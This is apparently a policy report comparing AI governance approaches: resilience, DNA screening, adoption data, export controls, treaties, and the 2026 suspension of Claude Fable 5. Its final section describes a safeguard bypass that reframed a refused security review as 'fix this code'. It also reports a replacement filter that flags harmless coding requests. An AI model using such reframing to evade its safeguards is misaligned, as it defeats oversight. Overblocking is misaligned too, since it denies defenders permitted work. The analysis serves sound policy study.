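Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may make information about biological weapons easier to obtain. In their 2026 essay, they argue that an attacker would still need materials, specialized equipment and practical skill, and that governments can strengthen defenses at these later steps without controlling AI. The measures in the table come from their essays and from the indicators in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025). The right-hand column is this report's assessment.

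| Step | Defense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Getting materials | Screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials | One careless supplier may be enough |
| Getting equipment | Limits on access and standards for equipment | Many machines have ordinary uses |
| Making the agent | The attacker's lack of practical skill | Nobody controls this barrier, and AI may lower it |
| Releasing it | Disease monitoring, trained responders and stocks of medicine | These act only after people have been exposed |

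Practical skill is the least dependable of these barriers. The 2026 laboratory trial may make it look stronger than it is, because much of the failure there came at a step where the models gave bad advice, which newer models do less often. A government cannot decide how fast this barrier weakens, and as it weakens, a country depends more on controlling materials.

DNA screening is the most specific proposal. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can make it better at recognizing dangerous sequences. The screening software will need regular updates, because AI can also help people design dangerous sequences that do not resemble known ones.

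The rules on DNA screening have been weak given its importance. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen their orders, but it did not cover privately funded buyers. A May 2025 executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework. In their assessment of Australia that year, Gandhi and colleagues listed introducing such screening among the country's opportunities for improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives DNA screening as an example of resilience and describes current resilience efforts in general as "uneven and largely untested".

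Governments could test this defense directly. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help and see where the defenses fail. For DNA screening, officials could place disguised orders with many suppliers and count how many each one filled. They would then know which suppliers to deal with first, which they couldn't learn from an estimate of the probability of a biological attack.

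### Who has to act and pay

Kapoor and Narayanan want government to do most of the organizing. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they ask it to pass laws, provide money, coordinate its agencies, build early warning systems and quickly tell exposed organizations how to protect themselves. They also want experts to use AI to test the defenses of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses as well as technology companies, and they want people rewarded for reporting flaws in products outside the technology industry. They call Project Glasswing and a similar grant program at OpenAI important but insufficient.

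"AI as a Normal Technology" says that building resilience would be far less burdensome than limiting who can have powerful AI, but it gives no cost for either. The claim is plausible if "burden" means restrictions on freedom. It is less obvious if "burden" means public spending, since resilience programs would have to reach thousands of organizations, while limits on access would have to reach only a few companies.

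They attribute governments' neglect of resilience mainly to how governments work. Resilience requires many agencies and organizations to act together, but US lawmaking has accumulated so many procedures and veto points that it struggles to coordinate them. By contrast, a president can act alone against a few AI companies, and voters may like seeing the burden fall on the companies that created the risk. Congress has not even passed measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as legal protection for safety researchers.

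Limited capacity affects defense at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that maintains the national database of software flaws. NIST adds details to entries to help organizations decide what to fix. It did this for more than 42,000 flaws in 2025 but can no longer keep up, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to use, or that affect federal systems or critical software. This is a sensible way to ration staff time, but a clinic with an obscure appointment system may get less help just as AI increases the number of flaws.

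Narayanan and Kapoor reject limits on who can have AI partly because governments could not enforce them, but their alternative depends on the kind of government work that they say the United States does badly.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best reply is that resilience helps even when it is only partly achieved. A single leak can defeat a policy of keeping a dangerous model secret, but if only half of a country's hospitals improve their security, those hospitals are still safer. This argument is strong for most computer security but much weaker for DNA screening, because an attacker turned away by nine companies can go to a tenth. That strengthens the case for legally requiring every supplier to screen.

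The Glasswing results also suggest how to spend limited money. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers handle reports. A government could fund much more of this work, since companies and public bodies depend on software that volunteers maintain. Paying maintainers and large suppliers would probably get faster results than offering every school an AI tool that its staff don't have time to use.

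### A competitive reason to prepare

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026), a researcher at the US research organization RAND, gives governments a more self-interested reason to invest. He thinks damaging AI incidents may become routine. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and that leave little time to correct errors. Adding AI agents to power networks or supply chains makes such systems more complex.

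Jackson argues that countries should compete over the net benefits of AI. Suppose that one country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $40 billion to accidents and attacks, while a slower adopter gains $80 billion and loses $10 billion. The slower adopter ends up $10 billion a year ahead. These numbers are invented and Jackson's own scenarios are hypothetical, so the argument shows only that resilience could decide the competition.

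Jackson's approach might persuade a government that cares more about economic rivalry than about safety. It works best for protections that mainly benefit the country paying for them, such as backup power for hospitals. A fix to open-source software helps a country's rivals just as much, so each country has a reason to wait for another to pay. Jackson also wants individuals, companies, cities and states to act, as they did in civil defense and in preparing for terrorism after 2001. This would make resilience less dependent on Congress, though small organizations would still need outside help.

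Much like Narayanan and Kapoor, Bernardi and colleagues start by observing that dangerous capabilities spread because training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. They conclude that rules on models will become less effective over time, but they still want such rules alongside adaptation. They compare this to climate policy, in which governments reduce emissions and also prepare for the warming that occurs anyway. Someone can therefore accept most of the case for resilience without accepting the program's opposition to restrictions on models.

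### Measuring whether a country is ready

Gandhi and colleagues try to give governments a way to tell whether they have done enough, which neither the program nor Jackson's proposal does. They score a country on three things. Vulnerability covers existing conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is the ability to respond to a shock immediately, and adaptive capacity is the ability to reduce the risk over time. For cyberattacks, coping capacity includes the number of security professionals and how quickly organizations install patches. For biological attacks, it includes emergency plans and stocks of medicine.

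In a trial on Australia, they identified several weaknesses, including stockpiles for health emergencies and security practices within government. They could not say whether the country was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. They also found no cybersecurity index with usefully detailed data. Some of their suggested measures are crude, such as estimating the number of security professionals from the number of people registered on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

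A few simple measures would improve on the figures that Anthropic publishes. The number of flaws found is a poor measure of safety if nobody fixes them. A government could instead track how many days hospitals take to install an urgent patch and how long they would need to restore their records from backups. It could publish the results by region and direct money to the slowest regions.

### Where resilience is weakest

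Early access has mostly gone to organizations that many others depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in June, including some in power, water and healthcare, and estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such organizations makes sense because their fixes reach everyone who uses their software. But Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need advanced tools. In October it opened its most capable models to more security teams, with fewer restrictions for those that pass stricter checks.

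Access is of little use to a school with no security team. It needs software that is safe by default, automatic updates, and someone to call after an attack. The program could provide these, but only if governments treat them as public services and do not expect every school to become skilled at defending itself.

In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so early access gives defenders only a short head start. Large companies such as Mozilla have used early access well, but most open-source projects have not been able to. Three security groups concluded in a joint report, covered by CyberScoop in June, that organizations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI.

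These flaws are not a reason to reject resilience, since they would also exist if governments restricted AI. But they make the time before a capability spreads valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this when they say that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. For resilience to work for slow defenders, their program needs measures that slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, at least briefly.

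Resilience works best when people can recover from an attack and learn from it, as when a company restores its files. It works less well against a pandemic, because the deaths cannot be reversed. The definition of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor adopt makes this easy to overlook, because it concerns whether a system survives. Under that definition, a society could count as resilient if it kept its government, economy and laws through a disaster that killed millions of people.

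Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides incidents in which AI systems escape human control into those from which recovery would be extremely costly and those from which it would be impossible. Response plans are useful only for the first kind. For the second, a society has to change the conditions in advance so that recovery stays possible, for example by making sure that people can physically shut down power plants. He also wants reserves of food and medicine, partly because officials will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they know that people can survive it. His framework is a proposal that nobody has tested in a real emergency.

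The same reasoning applies to an engineered virus. Hospitals and vaccines can reduce the number of deaths, but the most valuable defenses, such as DNA screening, stop anyone from making the virus. Mandatory screening is itself precautionary, so for the worst biological risks, Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with people who want to restrict AI models largely about where to put the restriction. Restricting DNA orders is less burdensome, but it works only if every supplier screens properly, and governments would have to achieve this before the other barriers to making a weapon become much weaker.

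## Speeding useful adoption and adapting institutions

Slow adoption leaves schools and hospitals poorly defended against AI-assisted attacks, and it also delays the benefits they could get from AI. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should help AI spread, because its benefits will not arrive automatically. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries differ greatly in how well they spread an innovation through their economies, with large effects on growth and national power. If Ding is right, a country with no leading AI company could still gain more from AI than a country that has several but whose businesses make little use of the technology.

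Some obstacles to AI adoption are worth keeping. FDA review delays sepsis alarms, for example, but it may also stop a bad one. Doubt about whether a contract is valid, however, delays business without protecting anyone. Many rules cause both kinds of delay, so governments have to work out which part to keep.

### What governments can do

Clear law can speed adoption by removing doubt. A company will hesitate to sign contracts online if a court might refuse to enforce them. The US ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures and records legally valid, and Narayanan and Kapoor credit it with an important role in the growth of online commerce. Similarly, it was unclear until 2016 how liability law applied to small drones. After the Federal Aviation Administration set rules, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. The timing doesn't prove that the rules caused the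 growth, but it is plausible that they did, because businesses can plan more easily when they know their legal duties.

Governments can also fund things that become more valuable as automation increases, such as worker training. Companies underinvest in these because everyone benefits, including competitors. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) describes adoption as a social process in which early users show others what a tool is good for, and most people wait until its usefulness is obvious. Training could shorten that wait. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* describes a US survey in which half of small-business workers used AI at work, but only about one in ten respondents said they had been offered formal training.

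Government agencies can also speed adoption by digitizing and publishing their records, which lets people use AI to answer questions that the records previously could not help with. A more reliable electricity grid helps too, because AI services need power. But the same grid powers the training of new models, so someone who fears rapid frontier development would not consider the investment harmless.

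News publishers own material that would improve chatbots, but they distrust AI companies and can't bargain collectively. Narayanan and Kapoor consider many of the deals signed so far exploitative. They suggest the law could require negotiation under a regulator's supervision, which would make publishers more willing to license their work. They think protecting publishers is arguably a better reason for such a rule than increasing licensing.

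Narayanan and Kapoor want stronger safety nets to compensate people who lose work to automation, and they want governments to consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. In his interview with Mounk for Persuasion, Narayanan rejects the view of some technology leaders that the problem requires at least a universal basic income. That view assumes mass unemployment within a year or two, which would leave people no time to learn new skills. Narayanan expects them to have time, though he concedes that policymakers took well over a decade to respond to social media.

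Governments also have to decide how quickly to use AI themselves. New York City launched a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, evidently without testing it enough. Moving too slowly is also risky, because people already ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare rules, and the companies behind them are less accountable than a public agency. The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley calls it a "procedure fetish" when agencies add procedures to appear legitimate and then lose legitimacy by performing badly. Official caution doesn't keep AI out of government either. In a survey cited by the AI Futures Project, 51% of government employees used it daily or several times a week. A tax office could avoid moving too fast or too slowly by letting staff draft answers with a chatbot, counting its mistakes, and opening it to the public once it does better than the telephone line.

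### Why cheaper legal work may not make law cheaper

Narayanan and Kapoor have examined these obstacles most closely in law. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes what lawyers produce, such as briefs and contracts, from what clients want, such as a settled dispute. AI can make a brief cheaper to write without making the dispute cheaper to settle.

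US law forbids people without a license to apply legal knowledge to someone else's case. More than 70% of people sued over debts lose because they never respond, even though many of the suits have no merit. New York offers a check-box form for responding, but one of the defenses listed is "laches", a doctrine about unreasonable delay that few nonlawyers know. A nonprofit called Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form and asked a court to protect them from prosecution. It won an injunction, which an appeals court then overturned. An AI tool could give the same help at little cost, but whoever offered it would run a similar legal risk. Debt collectors already use technology to file suits cheaply, so the rule mainly holds back defendants.

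Most states also restrict who may share in legal fees, which deters outside investment and keeps many firms small. A 2017 survey found that lawyers collected payment for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day. Much of the remaining time went to finding clients, administration and billing. A larger company could centralize this work, and AI could reduce it even for a small firm.

Another problem is that lawyers compete against each other. In discovery, when the two sides of a lawsuit exchange evidence, searchable digital files should have made documents cheaper to review, but they also let each side demand more documents and send the other large numbers of irrelevant ones. Fortune 200 companies reported that their average costs for larger lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence is too limited to show how much of the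 increase was due to digitization. Their argument also doesn't apply where there is no opposing side, as in estate planning.

Even if AI did most of the lawyers' work, judges would still need time to decide cases. The scholar Yonathan Arbel roughly estimates that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold. Courts could respond by taking longer or by delegating more decisions to assistants, as some state courts have already done with debt cases.

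Arizona and Utah have both tried loosening the rules. Arizona ended its restrictions on who may own a law firm, and the number of authorized providers rose from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah let companies apply for exemptions from both the ownership and the licensing rules. Its supreme court later raised the requirements, and the number of providers fell from 39 to 11, although the state's oversight office had received only 20 complaints in total. Curl and colleagues see little evidence here of harm to consumers. But they also argue that clients find legal work hard to judge even in hindsight, which makes a low number of complaints weak evidence of quality.

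Loosening the licensing rules without changing the courts could worsen the backlog, because more people would file and contest suits. Curl and colleagues therefore also discuss hiring more judges, having courts appoint neutral experts, and offering AI arbitration to parties who freely choose it. Rich clients could still get tools that poor ones cannot afford, a worry raised by a former managing partner of a large law firm in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Tech Opens Potential for Affordable Legal Help*.

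### Whether diffusion is slow

Lawyers can adopt AI quickly while their clients save nothing. The dispute over diffusion therefore needs separate figures for how many people use AI, how much they use it, and its economic effect.

The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals buying sepsis software, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. It cites surveys in which 62% of programmers used AI to write code and 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The doctors mostly did so without waiting for their institutions. In another survey, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by 2025, according to the group, people were having a few hundred million conversations with it every day.

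Bick, Blandin and Deming, economists who run a national survey of AI use, compared the adoption of generative AI with that of earlier technologies, measuring each from its first mass-market product. By late 2024, overall use of generative AI had grown faster than use of the personal computer or the internet, but its use at work had grown only about as fast as the computer's. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a chatbot costs far less to try than a computer did. They also point out that although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

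Newer figures vary just as widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys for the Federal Reserve, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) updates one of them. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* tracks the hours workers say they save. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports effects on profit from the consulting firm McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people.

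| Measure | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 19.8% | May 2026 | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Workers whose employer has adopted AI | 78% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Workers who use it for work daily | 12% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Work hours saved by generative AI | 2.2% | Early 2026 | FRED |
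| Respondents who credit AI with some operating profit | 37% | May–June 2026 | Tinkoff and colleagues |

The Census figure of 19.8% and the figure of 78% can both be right. The Census figure describes the typical business, which is small. Firms with at least 250 employees are the most likely to use AI, and they make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of the workers.

The Census trend is harder to read because the bureau changed its question. It originally asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", and the share answering yes grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, to a little under 10%. In November the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share rose to about 18% by the end of the year, mostly because of the new wording. From December to May the share stayed between 17% and 20%, with no significant growth among firms with fewer than 20 employees.

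These numbers support the idea that AI is spreading slowly among small firms, but short dips are poor evidence for it. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* interpreted a decline under the old question as a sign that demand had stopped growing in late 2025. In the same months, the survey of workers recorded its fastest growth yet in AI use at work.

Adoption estimates also depend on who is surveyed. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) bases its figure on a survey of small-business owners who had attended a Goldman Sachs training program. Among the smallest firms in the Census survey, fewer than 20% used AI. Owners who sign up for business training are probably unusual, and even in that group only 15% had fully integrated AI into their main operations.

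The Census data also partly confirm that workers adopt AI without their institutions. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. So in at least 5% of firms, workers used AI even though the firm had not adopted it in any function.

By workers' own estimates, AI saves 2.2% of working time, or about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who never use it. The figure was 1.6% a year earlier, so the savings are growing quickly from a low base. However, an hour saved doesn't always produce an hour's extra output.

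In McKinsey's survey, the share of large companies deploying AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year, and 80% of respondents said that AI made them more productive. Yet the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. That figure would not reflect growing gains at firms that already benefited, but the share of respondents who attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its impact significant was also flat, at about 6%. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it had no obvious reason to understate the gains.

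According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない?* (2026), a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries found that 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. Software has adopted AI fastest, but even there, Narayanan says, the number of employed engineers is still growing although AI now writes most of the code. Engineers have used the time they saved to decide what to build, check it and take responsibility for it.

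So far, the evidence supports the AI Futures Project on the number of users and Narayanan and Kapoor on economic effects. It doesn't settle whether larger economic effects will follow, because electricity's gains also came late. The AI Futures Project would add that national averages miss the adopters it considers decisive, including AI laboratories. A few aggressive adopters can start a dangerous race, but national productivity depends on the many firms that follow.

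### Whether faster adoption erodes human influence

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that widespread adoption could itself be dangerous, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. Replacing people with cheaper AI may be sensible for a single organization, but when many do it, people have less power to correct institutions that no longer need them as much. These losses of influence can also reinforce one another, for example if companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to shape the law. A government that sped up adoption would leave less time to notice these changes.

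Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's work to consist increasingly of directing and supervising AI systems, and they want regulation to help keep people in control. They also take slow, cumulative harms such as inequality and concentrated power very seriously, though they doubt these would threaten humanity's existence.

But Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to bring about most of this supervision, and their essay explains how competition can undermine it. If a person has to approve every decision, they write, that person tends to start approving without checking, or a less safe competitor wins. They think lighter supervision, such as monitoring and audits, avoids the problem. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that monitoring and audits also cost money, and that a competitor could skip them too.

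In their study of legal services, Curl and colleagues reject replacing human judges and warn courts against adopting AI merely to keep up with a flood of AI-written filings. They propose that institutions decide deliberately where people must stay in charge, then pay for enough judges to make that possible. Regulators could apply the same approach to welfare decisions or policing, but they would have to give up some of the savings that make AI attractive.

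Current evidence of displacement is limited. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 66% of firms using AI used it only to assist with tasks, and 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. These figures are weak evidence about the later systems that worry Kulveit and colleagues, which could do most jobs. A more useful finding for policy is that job cuts were more common in firms that used AI across more functions and invested more in it. Wider use by workers in their own tasks had no significant link to cuts once the researchers accounted for those two factors.

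These are correlations, but they suggest that a government worried about human influence could help employees use AI in their own work before subsidizing the automation of whole departments. The economy might grow more slowly as a result, since the companies that gained most from AI in McKinsey's survey had redesigned their workflows around it.

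## Deciding whether to restrict, license or pause frontier models

Most of the program recommends government action, but its advice on frontier models is mainly about what governments should avoid. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose release licenses and bans on open weights, tolerate export controls on chips, and have written little about pauses. They argue that governments cannot enforce such restrictions for long, and that trying would concentrate the market and expand state power. Events in 2026 tested the claim about enforcement.

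### What each measure has to monitor

Under a release license, a developer gives a new model to a government agency, which tests it and decides whether the developer may release it. The agency has to find every model that needs a license, including those whose developers never apply. That gets harder as training gets cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that many organizations already publish their code, data and methods.

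Few of these difficulties apply to the most capable current models. A handful of large companies train them, in data centers that are hard to hide, and those companies could not openly defy a license and stay in business. The difficulties arise when smaller developers reach the same level. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner separates policies aimed at whichever models are most advanced at the time from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given model falls quickly. By her account, work that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Licensing can therefore keep covering the most advanced models, but it can't stop a particular dangerous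 capability from becoming widely available.

Chip export controls act at an earlier stage, by requiring sellers of advanced AI chips to get permission before shipping them to certain countries. To enforce them, officials have to track chips through resellers and catch smugglers. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say that reasonable people can disagree about how strict these controls should be. They think the controls do far less to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals, who can download an open model or pay for access to a closed one. Toner likewise thinks the controls are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement, but more realistic as a limit on who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

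Chip companies say that if the United States doesn't sell chips abroad, China will. In an 80,000 Hours interview that touched on a large sale to the United Arab Emirates, Toner and her host, Rob Wiblin, dismissed this argument because China could not make those chips. Wiblin also quotes her as saying that there has been "very little agreement" on what export controls are for. Without an agreed goal, nobody can judge whether the controls work, because the same rule could slow a rival state's largest projects and do nothing about terrorists.

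A ban on open weights would bar developers from releasing the weights of models above some level of capability. Officials would have to watch for uploads anywhere in the world, since one copy is enough to spread the model. Closed models spread capabilities too, so Kapoor and Narayanan expect that a government serious about nonproliferation would end up restricting paid access as well. They ask how far supporters of such measures would go, and whether they would require approval for every release or limit the movement of AI researchers between countries.

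Supporters could answer by writing a limit into the law. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. A similar rule for AI would punish a person who adapted a model for a terrorist but would not restrict ordinary publication. This is close to the program's preference for regulating use.

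Narayanan and Kapoor also call nonproliferation brittle, because a single leak or a breakthrough that makes training cheap can undo it. They extend this criticism to restrictions built into the model, such as removing its dangerous knowledge or preventing customers from modifying it, though they allow limited exceptions. Their argument is strong against a government that restricts models and neglects everything else, but much weaker against Bernardi and colleagues, who want both restrictions and societal adaptation.

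### Where the nuclear comparison breaks

Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments could enforce it to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. They see no equivalent for AI, since the core techniques are well known and rival states can match the best models within months. Governments also did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, whereas they will keep facing the same questions with new digital technologies.

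Toner illustrates the difference by imagining that building a bomb took less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks a lasting ban on a fixed AI capability would become invasive and ineffective in the same way.

Other researchers reply that AI does have a physical bottleneck. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, several of which treat advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, has turned this idea into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial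 Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) points out that frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a concentrated supply chain. Governments could therefore locate existing chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them.

The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10^15 useful operations per second, a hidden cluster of 16 would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations but only a week to reach 10^22. The limit would therefore make a banned run very slow but do little to prevent a smaller run without the required approval.

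Chips are a bottleneck for training a new frontier model, but not for spreading an existing one. Every additional nuclear bomb needs more uranium, whereas a developer needs a huge cluster of chips only once, to train the model, which is then a file that people can copy. Chip controls are therefore better suited to preventing the creation of a superintelligence than to keeping an existing model away from criminals.

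Even the bottleneck on training becomes less restrictive over time. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to make models trained at the treaty's limit more capable, perhaps much more so. The treaty would therefore also ban some AI research, and officials would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this kind of escalation, writing that effective restrictions would need "increasingly draconian measures".

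Verification is difficult too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that are not ready, such as chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors physical access to the chips so that the treaty would not have to wait for these tools, but this access would expose more of each country's commercial and military secrets.

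Hatz thinks the comparison is useful even where it fails, because nuclear history includes failures worth studying. After the Second World War, the American Baruch Plan would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to one study she reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. By this reasoning, the United States and China will not agree to restrain AI until both think restraint makes them safer.

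### How much time a restriction buys

If a country keeps its best closed models off the market, it can deny their capabilities to criminals only until someone publishes an equally good open model. The lag between closed and open models therefore limits what the country can gain. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models were about 4 months behind. The UK AI Security Institute found a lag of 4 to 7 months for two Chinese models on cyber tasks. These figures roughly agree with Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of "at most a few months". Scher and colleagues estimate how long others would take to catch up if the leading countries stopped development altogether.

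| What is restricted | Who catches up | Time bought |
|---|---|---|
| One country's closed models | Open models in general | Up to about 4 months |
| One country's closed models with hacking skills | Two Chinese models | Up to 4–7 months |
| All frontier development in the US | The nearest Chinese company | About 6 months |
| All frontier development in the US and China | The next closest developer elsewhere | Probably a couple of years |

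The two camps roughly agree that a country can achieve little alone. MIRI's researchers conclude that a halt has to be global, while Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should put resilience first.

The lag gives defenders a rough deadline. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open models trail by 4 to 7 months, one with similar hacking skills would have been expected between August and November. An American ban on open weights would have done little to change that timing if the model came from China, as both models the UK institute measured did.

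A government could try to extend the period by reviewing models before their release. The 30-day review that Hassabis proposed in July would add a month to a lag of 4 to 7 months if other developers begin to catch up only after the release, for instance by studying the new model's answers. If they are advancing independently, the review won't delay the open model, though it will keep the closed one from attackers for a month.

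These estimates are uncertain because an average across many tasks can hide a much longer or shorter lag on the task that matters, such as designing a virus. Comparisons between released models also miss any lead companies have in unreleased ones.

### Using a short delay

Toner argues that a few months can be valuable if people use them. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Her suggestions include helping critical infrastructure operators change their security practices, building new frontier capabilities into widely used defensive software, and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. She stresses that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or pandemic preparedness and offers these suggestions as a sketch.

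Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is limited nonproliferation, including the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents lag behind. The other is better forecasting, which requires no restrictions. If developers can tell six months in advance that a capability is coming, a lag of 4 to 7 months becomes 10 to 13 months of preparation. She thinks the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices create known biological threats, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

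Kapoor and Narayanan see some value in voluntary testing before release, and they write that restricting access to advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run". But they worry that temporary restrictions will become permanent as each new model raises the same fears. Toner also opposes indefinite restrictions. She suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, and would be more persuasive if they admitted it.

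A government that accepts this argument should tie the delay to a task that someone can finish before it ends. A software company can fix a flaw and distribute the update within a few months. A small hospital will struggle to hire and train a security team that quickly, and a law on DNA screening may take years. Much of the work therefore has to start before the dangerous capability appears, which makes forecasting more useful than a slightly longer delay.

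Toner admits that her approach could fail if several threats arrive at once, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking. She also limits it to misuse, writing that humans have long experience of adapting to people misusing tools but no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted a frontier model that was already on sale. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US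 government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government used export control powers, which can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. On 26 June, the government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

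The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers described a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request, describes the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked the model to review code with known or planted flaws for security problems, and it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that test the repairs.

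Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says many less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an American order cannot restrict. If these tests are right, the technique in the report added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Moussouris also considered the behavior ordinary defensive work.

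The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless (2026) sets out the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believed that a bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious response was to stop access first and settle the technical questions later. That is a good reason for a brief emergency stop, but a weaker one for keeping the models from vetted defenders for two weeks.

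The suspension interrupted a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it took a tool away from the defenders in Project Glasswing. It also had a lasting downside, because Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. CyberScoop expected the filter to make defensive work with Fable 5 even harder. Moussouris had warned of this result, because the request that got around the safeguards is one defenders make every day.

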